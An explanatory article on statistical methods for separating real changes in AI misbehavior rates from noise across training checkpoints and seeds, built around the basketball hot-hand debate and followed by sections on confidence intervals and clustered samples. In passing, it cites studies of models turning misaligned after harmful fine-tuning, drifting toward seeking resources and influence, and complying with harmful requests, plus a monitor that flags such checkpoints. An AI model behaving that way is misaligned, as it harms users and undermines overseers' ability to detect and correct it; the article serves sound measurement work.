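# How to tell real behavioral shifts from noise across training checkpoints and random seeds

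## Checkpoints, seeds and the rates measured on them

Developers of AI language models track how often a model misbehaves, for example by deceiving a user or helping with a request it ought to refuse. They measure this at several points in a model's training, and sometimes on several models trained in the same way. Some of the differences between these measurements reflect a change in the model, and some are chance. Telling the two apart is a statistical problem with a history outside AI. A closely related problem in basketball is the "hot hand", the question of whether a player's runs of successful shots are longer than chance would produce.

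### Training runs, checkpoints and seeds

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns an input text into a response by passing it through layers of connected units. Each connection has a weight, which is its strength, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Post-training then refines the network with methods that include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that developers want and penalizes those they don't. A training run is one complete execution of such a stage.

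At each step of a training run, the training program takes a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the model's weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step, which an evaluator can load and question like a finished model. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used pre-training runs of 143,000 steps with 154 checkpoints each. Fine-tuning runs are shorter. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) saved one checkpoint after each of five passes over the data. Companies also test intermediate checkpoints. Anthropic reports evaluating snapshots from various points in training in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing.

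Training also uses a random number generator to set the weights' starting values and the order of the examples. The seed is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. In pre-training, the seed determines the starting weights and the make-up of each batch. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the seed mostly determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any weights the method adds. Even a fixed seed does not guarantee an identical run. The documentation of PyTorch, a common neural network library, describes ways to limit the remaining randomness, but only for a specific platform, device and release.

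Papers often also use "seed" for the number that controls a finished model's random word choices when it generates a response. "Sampling seed" is a clearer name for this number. Changing it takes a few minutes of computing, while a different training seed requires a new training run.

### From responses to a rate

To measure a behavior rate, an evaluator needs a fixed list of prompts, a way to sample responses and a judge. The model generates each response one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token. The judge, usually another language model with written instructions, marks whether each response shows the behavior. If it marks k of n responses as showing the behavior, the measured rate is k/n.

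A measured rate depends on which responses count toward k and n. Fraser and colleagues used 440 unsafe instructions and measured the share that the model fulfilled. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, studied emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave each response an alignment score. They dropped refusals, computer code and incoherent text, and counted the remaining responses with scores below 30 as misaligned. Under such a rule, a checkpoint that starts to refuse more of the questions has a smaller n, so its misalignment rate can rise even if it gives no more misaligned responses than before.

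The settings of the model under test matter at least as much. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, then asked it questions about expanding its own resources and influence. When the model reasoned before answering, it gave the aligned answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice, a gap well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap for the same weights was 30 points. Two checkpoints are comparable only if the evaluator holds the prompts, temperature, reasoning setting and judge constant.

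In an invented example, a training run has 20 checkpoints. At each one, an evaluator asks the same 8 questions and samples 50 responses to each, which makes 400 responses per checkpoint and 8,000 in all. The measured rate of misaligned responses stays near 5%, or about 20 of the 400. Then one checkpoint gives 16 misaligned responses and the next gives 28, raising the rate from 4% to 7%. This rise could reflect a change in the model or only sampling noise. The average rate also doesn't show how misaligned responses are spread across the questions. A rate of 5% could mean 5% on every question, or 40% on one question and zero on the other seven.

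### Three sources of variation

Some of the movement comes from which responses the evaluator happened to sample. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt under 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got mixed verdicts. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and inconsistency in the judge. Verdicts also depend on which judge is used. Two judges given the same responses from two of the models agreed on 89% of them.

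Such flips partly cancel out across prompts, so a rate is steadier than the verdict on any single prompt, but it still varies. Kaplan ran a null test, measuring the same model twice with nothing changed in between. On 180 questions, the two readings typically differed by about 3 points. The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. In the invented run, if the responses are independent of one another and the true rate is exactly 5%, chance alone puts the count between about 12 and 28 in 19 tests out of 20, a measured rate between 3% and 7%.

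Sampling more responses does not remove the drift between neighboring checkpoints. Every training step changes the weights, so neighboring checkpoints are different models whose true rates can differ, though the difference may disappear a few checkpoints later. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on one science test still ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights, when little learning remains. Tests with only two possible answers can be noisier. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 dropped several of them because, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), models tended to swing between giving mostly one answer and mostly the other.

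Changing the random seed can also change a model's measured behavior. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled was 0.73 for one seed and 0.82 for another, although some of that gap may be sampling variation. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), an account of building a small Turkish language model, models trained with the same recipe but three different seeds had 46, 30 and 59 failures on the same behavior test. Their helpfulness scores spanned six points, nearly the full range across the last fourteen checkpoints from all recipes. But when Kaplan repeated fine-tuning runs with new seeds, the results agreed within their margins of error.

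One can write a single measurement as a sum:

measured rate = average for the training method + lasting departure of this run + passing fluctuation at this checkpoint + sampling and judging error

Sampling more responses reduces only the sampling error. Averaging over several neighboring checkpoints also reduces the fluctuation between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues average each run's final checkpoints, then take the standard deviation of those averages across runs. Detecting a run's lasting difference from runs with other seeds requires training another run.

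The sum leaves out noise from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from resampling answers to a given question from the noise that comes from testing these questions rather than others equally good. A curve of scores over training doesn't show the second kind, because the questions are the same at every checkpoint. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. With only 8 questions, an evaluator could sample thousands of responses, confidently establish that the rate on those questions has doubled, and still know little about the rate on other similar questions.

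### Four claims that need different evidence

The weakest conclusion an evaluator can draw from a rise in the misbehavior rate is that one checkpoint misbehaves more than another. The evaluator can test this without further training by sampling fresh responses from both checkpoints, using the same questions and judge. If the rates were 4% and 7% the first time and are 5% and 5% the second, the original difference was probably noise.

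A run contains a jump if the rate settled at a new level. Showing this takes enough checkpoints before and after the jump to establish both levels, with separate responses sampled from each checkpoint. The test also has to account for how many pairs of checkpoints were compared. Twenty checkpoints make 19 pairs of neighbors, so if the rate never moved, a test with a 5% false positive rate will still report about one change per run on average. Picking out the largest gap and testing it as if it were the only one considered makes a false positive much more likely than 5%.

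Neither kind of evidence is enough to conclude much about the training method. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact, a single trained model, from the procedure that produced it: the architecture, the data, how the starting weights are set and the training objective. To study the procedure behind BERT, an influential early language model, they trained it 25 times with different seeds. To claim that a method tends to produce a behavior, a researcher needs repeated runs like these, because all 8,000 responses in the invented example come from a single run and count as one observation of the method. The researcher also needs a comparison. Kaplan compared harmful fine-tuning with fine-tuning on correct advice, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals.

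Testing the last claim, that a behavior appears suddenly as models grow, requires training models at many sizes, preferably with several seeds at each. A jump within a training run is easily mistaken for evidence of this claim. Van der Wal and colleagues compared five model sizes with ten seeds each and found a sudden shift, between roughly step 100 and step 1,000, toward a strong preference for words that identify men. This is good evidence that the training method repeatedly produces an abrupt change during training, but not that the preference appears only once models are large enough. They also caution that the wide spread in their bias scores probably reflects small and unreliable tests more than real differences in bias.

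### False alarms, misses and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that nothing of interest happened. For two checkpoints, the null hypothesis is that their true rates are equal. For a training method, it concerns the average over seeds; Sellam and colleagues use the null hypothesis that a change to the procedure brings no improvement. The researcher then calculates how often chance would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true, and rejects the hypothesis if that probability is low, by convention below 5%.

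A false alarm is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a miss is failing to reject it when a real change has occurred. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change exists, so a test with 80% power misses one such change in five. Researchers can use power to choose the number of test items before collecting any data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a function that calculates this number from the gap one hopes to detect.

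Power, the chance of detecting a real shift, is usually lower than hoped. Kaplan computes the smallest shift detectable with 80% power as 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. (The 2.8 is 1.96, for the 5% false alarm rate, plus 0.84, for the 80% power.) With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points where answers varied more. With a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. In the invented run, a comparison of two checkpoints would detect a true doubling from 5% to 10% only about three times in four. That figure assumes independent responses, which is optimistic for any claim about more than the eight questions.

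"We found no change" can therefore mean very little. In safety work, missing a real change may be more dangerous than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation and perhaps a delayed release, while a miss lets an unsafe model through. Kaplan notes that someone who considers misses the worse error would choose a higher power and use more questions; going from 80% to 90% power makes the smallest detectable shift 1.16 times as large unless questions are added.

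Nghiem and colleagues report missed detections and false alarms separately. They measured behavior every 10 training steps, in runs with three seeds per setting, and labeled a checkpoint dangerous when its misalignment rate exceeded 6%. They then tested a monitor that predicts the label from the model's internal activity alone, which takes less compute than sampling and judging responses. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 1.8% of those, about four, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, about five. The labels are based on noisy rates, so a checkpoint whose true rate is 5.5% can be labeled safe or dangerous by chance. Since an alarm from this monitor only triggers a fuller behavioral test, its users can tolerate many false alarms. A published claim that a training method causes misalignment deserves a stricter standard, because other researchers can check it only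 by doing new training runs.

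## The hot hand debate and how its conclusion was reversed

A basketball player who takes 100 shots will have streaks of hits and misses even if the chance of hitting never changes, just as 100 coin flips will contain streaks of heads and tails. Nearly all players, coaches and fans nevertheless believe in the hot hand. For about three decades after 1985, most psychologists and economists who wrote on the subject considered this belief a mistake.

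### The 1985 study

The academic view came from *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), by the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky. They asked 100 basketball fans at Cornell and Stanford about an imaginary player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans expected him to make 61% of his shots after a hit and 42% after a miss. The psychologists then looked for such a gap in real shooting records.

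Two of their data sets came from professional games, and both have problems. Defenders can guard a player more closely after he hits a few shots, which lowers his hit rate just when he might be hot. Philadelphia 76ers players did hit less often after several hits, but later researchers found that the drop disappears after even partial adjustments for defense and shot location. Free throws have no defender, but they usually come in isolated pairs, so only one earlier shot can help predict the second.

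The main evidence was therefore a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell's men's and women's teams. For each player, the psychologists found a distance from which the player would hit about half of the shots. Each player then took 100 shots for small amounts of money, moving to a new spot after every one. (Three of the men took only 90, 75 and 50.) The psychologists compared each player's hit rate right after three hits in a row with the rate right after three misses in a row. The averages were 49% and 45%. If the true difference were zero, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

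They concluded that belief in the hot hand was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Their explanation was that people expect even short random sequences to look evenly mixed, so an ordinary streak seems to need a cause. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had called this error "belief in the law of small numbers" in 1971. Economists used the basketball result to support models in which investors read too much into a few good years.

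The 1985 test compared the observed difference with zero. Zero seems like the right baseline because a player with a constant chance of hitting is equally likely to hit after three hits and after three misses.

### The bias in three coin flips

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that zero is the wrong comparison. Their simplest example is a fair coin flipped three times. Each time heads comes up, an observer writes down the next flip, and at the end calculates the share of heads among the flips on the list. There are eight equally likely sequences:

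| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The share is defined for six of the sequences, and its average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Repeating the experiment many times and averaging the shares will therefore give a result close to 42%, even though the coin is fair and its flips are independent.

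Counting flips instead of sequences makes the bias disappear. Four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads. The bias comes from calculating a share for each sequence and then weighting all sequences equally. HHH contributes two heads to the column but gets the same weight as HTT, which contributes one tail. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky likewise calculated a share for each player and then averaged over the team.

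A second derivation shows why the error always goes in the same direction. Suppose the observer picks one flip at random from a sequence's list, and it is the second flip. The first flip must have been heads. If the second was tails, the third isn't on the list, so the observer was certain to pick the second. If the second was heads, the third is also on the list, so the observer had only a 1/2 chance of picking the second. A second flip picked this way is therefore twice as likely to be tails as heads, so its chance of being heads is 1/3. If the observer picks the third flip, the chance of heads is the usual 1/2, because no flip follows it. The observer is equally likely to pick either position, so the overall chance of heads is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is again 5/12.

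The theorem extends this to any series of n independent trials, where n is at least three and each trial has the same probability of success p, strictly between 0 and 1. The streak length k can be anything from 1 to n − 2. Among series with at least one trial that comes right after k successes in a row, the expected share of successes on such trials is less than p. Miller and Sanjurjo call this shortfall streak selection bias. A failure after a streak ends it, so none of the next k trials can count toward the share. A success continues the streak, so the next trial also counts. Failures therefore tend to occur in series where few trials count, and each of those trials has more weight in the share.

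Their paper also illustrates the bias with a lottery ticket. The seller flips a fair coin four times and calculates the share of heads on flips right after heads. The ticket pays $10 if the share is above one half and nothing if it is below. If the share is exactly one half or undefined, the seller starts again. Four of the possible sequences win and six lose, so the ticket is worth $4, although $5 looks like a fair price.

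### How the bias depends on length

For streaks of one, if a player hits h of n shots, the expected share of hits right after a hit is (h − 1)/(n − 1), because the first hit can't be counted again among the shots that might follow it. For 50 hits in 100 shots this is 49/99, only half a point below 50%. For streaks of three, removing three hits leaves 47 hits in 97 shots, or 48.5%, but the expected share is about 46%. The rest of the shortfall comes from overlap between streaks. Four hits in a row contain two streaks of three, so the shots that follow a streak bunch together in long runs of hits.

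Ritzwoller and Romano (*Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, 2021) simulated 100,000 series of 100 shots by a player with a constant 50% chance of hitting. The middle columns of the table are in percentage points. The last column shows how often a test that ignores the bias reports a hot hand; the test's intended false alarm rate is 5%.

| Streak length | Share after hits, minus overall share | Share after hits, minus share after misses | Actual false alarm rate |
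|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 3.9% |
| 2 | −1.6 | −3.2 | 2.9% |
| 3 | −4.1 | −8.0 | 2.0% |
| 4 | −9.0 | −17.7 | 1.0% |

The difference between the two shares has about twice the bias of either share alone, because the share of hits after hits is too low and, by the same argument, the share of hits after misses is too high. A test with such low false alarm rates will also miss many real hot hands.

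Ritzwoller and Romano also derive an approximation. For a 50% shooter taking n shots, with streaks of length k, the bias in the difference is about −(2^k − 1)/n. Lengthening the streak by one shot or halving the number of shots roughly doubles the bias. The approximation somewhat understates the bias for short series. For streaks of three in 40 shots, it gives −17.5 percentage points, while the exact figure is −20.

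The bias disappears as a series grows, but for long streaks it is still large at 100 trials. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is 35%. A series of 20 checkpoints is far shorter, so streak tests on training runs need particular care.

### The Cornell data again

A player who takes 100 shots with a constant 50% chance of hitting each one should, on average, have a hit rate 8 percentage points lower after three straight hits than after three straight misses. The Cornell players' hit rate was 4 points higher after three straight hits, a difference 12 points above what chance would produce.

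The players didn't all hit half their shots, so Miller and Sanjurjo calculated each player's expected difference from that player's own hit rate and number of shots, and subtracted it from the observed one. One woman never had a shot after three hits, which left 25 players. The correction raised their average difference from +3 to +13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7. That is a large effect, since the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 percentage points above the median one. The number of players with a positive difference rose from 15 to 19. Five players had differences that were individually significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two.

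The figures for individual players are rough because they rest on few shots. A 50% shooter takes only about 12 of 100 shots right after three straight hits, and one of the men took just three such shots and missed them all.

Two further analyses gave similar answers. If a player's chance of hitting is constant, every order of the same hits and misses is equally likely. Miller and Sanjurjo therefore used a permutation test, comparing each player's difference with the differences in reorderings of the same shots. The reordered series have the same selection bias as the original, so the test needs no correction for it. The test again showed a significant average effect and significant individual effects for five players.

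They also pooled all the players' shots, which nearly removes the selection bias, as counting all eight flips does in the coin example. The pooled estimate was +17 points, but pooling introduces an error in the opposite direction. Good shooters take most of the shots that follow three hits, and weak shooters take most of those that follow three misses, so a gap would appear even if nobody were streaky. Adjusting for each player's own hit rate removes that error but brings the selection bias back. Correcting both problems gave an estimate of +13.9 points, with a standard error of 5.8.

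The choice of three-hit streaks affects the size of the result more than its direction. The corrected difference was +5.4 points for streaks of two and +10 points for streaks of four, though the result for streaks of four was not statistically significant (standard error 6.9).

### Other shooting experiments

Simcha Avugos and colleagues repeated the Cornell experiment in 2013 with Olympic players, who took 40 shots each. The players hit about 52% after three hits and 54% after three misses, which seemed to confirm the 1985 result. But over so few shots, a random shooter would show a difference of −20 percentage points on average, so correcting for this changes the observed −2 to about +18. This estimate deserves less trust than the Cornell one because Miller and Sanjurjo could not get the raw data and instead adjusted the published averages, assuming that players hit half their shots. The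 correction is also larger than the estimate it produces.

The NBA's annual three-point contest comes close to an experiment, because players take 25 shots in a row with no defender. Jonathan Koehler and Caryn Conley examined four years of it in 2003 and found no hot hand, but their comparison had the same bias. Miller and Sanjurjo collected 28 years of contests, with 33 players who had each taken at least 100 shots. The average corrected difference was +8 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for 8 of the 33 players individually.

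Two more experiments had few players but many shots from each. In one from 1979, six players took 540 shots each, and the corrected difference was +7 points. In Miller and Sanjurjo's own experiment, eight players took at least 900 shots each, and the corrected difference was +4 points. All of these estimates are positive, but they are smallest in the experiments with the most shots per player. The estimates from the shorter experiments may be too high, although the players and conditions also differed.

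### Why a hit is a weak signal

Miller and Sanjurjo give a second argument that even the corrected figures may be too low. Suppose that being hot is a temporary state, such as good rhythm or concentration. Researchers can't observe this state directly, so they use a streak of hits as a sign of it. But players also hit three in a row when they aren't hot, so a comparison based on streaks mixes the two cases.

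An invented player shows how much this matters. The player hits 50% of shots normally and 70% when hot, is hot for 15% of shots, and stays in each state long enough that changes in the middle of a streak are rare. The chance of three hits in a row is 0.7³ = 0.343 when the player is hot and 0.5³ = 0.125 otherwise. The probability that the player is hot after three hits is then

(0.15 × 0.343) / (0.15 × 0.343 + 0.85 × 0.125) = 0.33.

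Two times out of three, then, the streak came from a player in the normal state. The hit rate on the next shot is 50% plus about a third of 20 points, or about 56.5%. After three misses, the player is hot only 4% of the time, and the hit rate is 50.7%. The gap between shots after three hits and shots after three misses is therefore about 6 points, even though being hot adds 20. The gap between shots after a single hit and shots after a single miss is only 2 points.

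Streak selection bias then lowers the estimate further. In simulations of players with hidden hot spells, Miller and Sanjurjo found a much larger total shortfall than the 8 points they had corrected for. The argument also helps explain why the other tests in the 1985 study found no evidence of a hot hand, because most of them depended on the relation between one shot and the next, where the signal is weakest.

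How much the corrected estimate understates the effect depends on what causes streaks. If a hit itself makes the next hit more likely, for instance by raising the player's confidence, there is no hidden state for the estimate to miss. In one version of that model, the 8-point correction is slightly too large for players who hit more than half their shots. Shooting records alone can't show which explanation is right, because a 6-point gap could come from a rare, powerful hot state or from a small boost after every streak. The weak-signal argument shows that a small gap is compatible with a large hot state, but not that such a state exists.

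### Shooter 109

Ritzwoller and Romano accept that the bias is real and that permutation tests deal with it, but they question how much one can conclude from the corrected data. They first asked which of the Cornell players still departed convincingly from randomness after allowing for the number of players tested. With 26 players and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the tests would flag at least one player by chance alone in about three out of four experiments.

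After correction for the number of tests, only one player, labelled Shooter 109 in the data set, stood out consistently across streak lengths. He missed his first nine shots and soon after made 16 out of 17. He then missed 15 out of 18 and went on to make 16 in a row. When Ritzwoller and Romano shuffled his shots, only about one reordering in 10,000 showed as strong a link between one shot and the next. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had noticed him too, but thought one significant result among 26 players could easily be luck. A result as extreme as his is very unlikely to be luck, even among 26 players.

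This is compatible with Miller and Sanjurjo's five significant players. Five out of 25 is more than chance would produce, so some of the five are probably streaky, but the count doesn't show which ones. The stricter test requires evidence strong enough to identify a particular player. A second player passed it, but only for streaks of two.

Ritzwoller and Romano go further and write that any evidence of streakiness in the Cornell data appears to be confined to Shooter 109. For all players together, their permutation tests of the difference between the two shares gave p-values of 0.146, 0.040, 0.004 and 0.072 for streaks of one, two, three and four. Without Shooter 109, only the result for streaks of three stayed significant.

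"Confined" is too strong. The surviving test is the one Miller and Sanjurjo relied on, and they chose it because people usually start to see a streak at the third repetition and shorter streaks are weaker signals. Removing the most extreme player after seeing the results also lowers the average of those who remain, even in random data. The average corrected difference, calculated from Miller and Sanjurjo's table, is about 11 points for the other 24 players and 13 with him included, so he makes the evidence more secure but doesn't account for most of the average effect.

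### What the experiments could detect

The more serious objection concerns statistical power. To judge whether the experiments were large enough, Ritzwoller and Romano had to assume how streaky real players might be. In their main scenario, half of all players are streaky. A streaky player makes 50% of shots overall, 53.8% after three hits and 46.2% after three misses. That 7.6-point gap equals the spread of the middle half of NBA players' shooting percentages in the 2018–19 season. They consider this assumption generous because it means a streaky player's form varies as much as ability varies among ordinary professionals.

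If the scenario is right, their formula gives the Cornell experiment a power of only about 25%. The number of shots needed for 80% power, with a 5% false alarm rate, is

((1.645 + 0.84) / (0.5 × 0.038))² ≈ 17,000,

where 0.5 is the share of players who are streaky and 0.038 is the change in their hit rate after a streak. The Cornell players took 2,515 shots between them. The other experiments that Ritzwoller and Romano examined, including the three-point contest, also had too little power in this scenario. Some would do reasonably well if a single hit or miss were enough to change a player's chances, because many more shots then carry information.

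The disagreement about size is about whether this scenario is realistic. It implies an average difference of 3.8 points across all players, while the corrected Cornell estimate is 13. That estimate has a standard error of 4.7, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 22 points, and the scenario lies at the lower edge. With a standard error that large, an estimate is significant only if it is above about 9 points. If the true difference is near 4, any significant estimate will be at least twice the true size.

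But the NBA comparison is also a judgment, because differences in ability between professionals don't firmly limit how much one player's form can vary during an afternoon. Ritzwoller and Romano also acknowledge that, because of low power, the data can't rule out a large effect.

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky took the Cornell data as evidence that players don't shoot in streaks, but when compared with the right baseline, the same data are evidence that at least some players do. It is still uncertain how many players are streaky and how streaky they are.

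Later studies of professional players have not settled the matter. In 2021, Miller and Sanjurjo extended their analysis of the three-point contest and again found considerable evidence of a hot hand. In 2024, Robert Lantis and Erik Nesson reanalyzed the contest and found the effect only among shots from the same location, which suggests that players were adjusting their aim to one spot. Such adjustment can't explain the Cornell result, because those players moved after every shot. In game data, Konstantinos Pelechrinis and Wayne Winston (2022) found a hot hand in only a small subset of players, and the effect was mostly small.

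### Whether people overestimate streaks

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded that belief in the hot hand was an illusion because they thought the hot hand did not exist. If some players are streaky, fans can be right that it exists and still overestimate its size. The fans in their survey expected a player's shooting percentage to be 19 points higher after a hit than after a miss. The Cornell data show no significant gap between shots after a single hit and shots after a single miss. But the fans were asked about an imaginary player, and Ritzwoller and Romano point out that the question's wording may have suggested that one shot affects the next.

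The 1985 study also included a betting game. Before each shot, the shooter and an observer each bet either high (winning 5 cents on a hit and losing 4 on a miss) or low (winning 2 and losing 1). The psychologists analyzed each bettor's predictions separately and concluded that the bettors couldn't predict the shots. When Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets, players hit about 7 percentage points more often when the bettor had predicted a hit. In their own experiment, they asked semi-professional players to rank their teammates by how much each one improved after three hits. The players hadn't watched the experiment, but their rankings correlated with the results at 0.60 in the expected direction.

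These results suggest that people who know the game can detect something real. They don't show whether people overestimate it, because bets and rankings don't provide an estimate in percentage points to compare with the measured effect. Ritzwoller and Romano propose an experiment in which an observer states the probability of a hit before every shot and earns more for accurate answers. The experiment would include enough shots to measure the players' streakiness as well.

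## Measuring a behavior's rate at one checkpoint

A checkpoint's measured behavior rate is an estimate from a limited sample of responses, often to just a few questions, and the judge that labels those responses makes mistakes. An evaluator needs to know how large the sampling and labeling errors are before looking for streaks or jumps across checkpoints.

### An interval for one rate

If an evaluator samples n independent responses and a share p of them show the behavior, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the invented run, a checkpoint with 20 misaligned responses out of 400 has a rate of 5% and a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate, so here it runs from 2.9% to 7.1%. If the evaluator repeated the whole measurement many times, about 95% of such intervals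 should contain the true rate.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for language model evaluations. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor for rare behaviors. With 2 cases in 400 responses, the interval runs from −0.2% to 1.2%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no cases, the interval has zero width, even though 400 responses can't rule out a low rate.

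Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. Bootstrap intervals, made by randomly redrawing the observed data thousands of times, also failed. They can't help when the behavior never appears in the data, because it won't appear in any redraw either.

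Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a similar Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a 5% test would not reject, using the standard error that each candidate rate implies. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 2 cases in 400, the Wilson interval is 0.14% to 1.8%. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve and gives 0.06% to 1.8%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary. The choice of interval matters much less for 20 cases in 400, where the Wilson interval is 3.3% to 7.6%, close to the simple formula's.

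### When no cases appear

If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no cases in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 400 responses contain no cases, the true rate is therefore probably below 0.75%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to public sets of harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. Small sets can miss rare harms, since a model that responds harmfully once in 1,000 times has a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses to 313 prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

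For still rarer behaviors, ordinary sampling requires too many responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an alternative called importance sampling. The evaluator samples from a second model that produces the harmful behavior more often, then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second.

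A bound from repeated responses applies only to the questions in the test. Suppose the evaluator saw no cases of the behavior in the invented run, with 50 responses to each of 8 questions. This result puts the rate on those questions below 0.75%. It is also compatible with 31% of all similar questions triggering the behavior, because a random set of eight would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

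### Repeated responses to the same question

The formulas so far assume that the 400 responses are independent. But they come from eight questions, and some questions provoke more misbehavior than others. If one question is especially provocative, all 50 responses to it are more likely to show misbehavior, which raises the measured rate.

The size of this problem depends on the intraclass correlation r, the share of the variance in single responses that comes from differences between questions. It is 0 if every question has the same rate, and 1 if repeated responses to the same question always give the same result. If the 5% rate in the invented run came entirely from one question with a rate of 40%, r would be about 0.37.

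For k questions with m responses each, the variance of the measured rate is

(p(1 − p)/k) × (r + (1 − r)/m) = (p(1 − p)/(km)) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

The last factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size. With m = 50 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so 400 responses estimate the rate on new questions only as precisely as 37 independent responses would. At a rate of 5%, the standard error grows from 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points.

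| Questions | Responses to each | Total responses | Effective sample size if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 37 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 143 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 222 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

With eight questions, the effective sample size can never exceed 8/0.2 = 40, however many responses the evaluator samples.

In Larsen's experiment on refusals, most prompts got the same verdict on all 20 responses, so 19 of those responses added no information. The judge could also label a response as partial help, so a changed verdict was not always a switch between refusal and compliance. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of prompts had mixed verdicts. Counting partial help as compliance lowered this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowered it to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text had by far the least stable verdicts.

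For a fixed total number of responses, an evaluator who wants only the average rate gets a better estimate from more prompts than from more responses to each. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is not enough, which is true for a verdict on a particular prompt. For one Llama model, a single response differed from the majority verdict on 7.5% of prompts. The share of prompts with mixed verdicts is a poor measure of the error in the average rate, and that share grows with the number of responses per prompt. A model that complies with a prompt 5% of the time has a 64% chance of complying at least once in 20 responses.

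The value of r varies widely between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it for related questions. In a set of school math problems made by changing the names and numbers in fixed templates, r was 0.74 for problems from the same template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 10 problems from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same software project, r was only about 0.03.

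The usual remedy is to calculate the standard error from group averages, here the average result for each question. Miller shows how to do this and warns against treating repeated answers as independent. With few groups, however, the data are too limited to show how much groups differ. When Qiu resampled whole templates, intervals for the set with 10 templates contained the right score 85% of the time, compared with 53% for tasks from only two software projects. Estimating r on separate pilot data and widening the ordinary intervals accordingly brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. An evaluator with eight questions should likewise estimate r from a larger set of similar questions.

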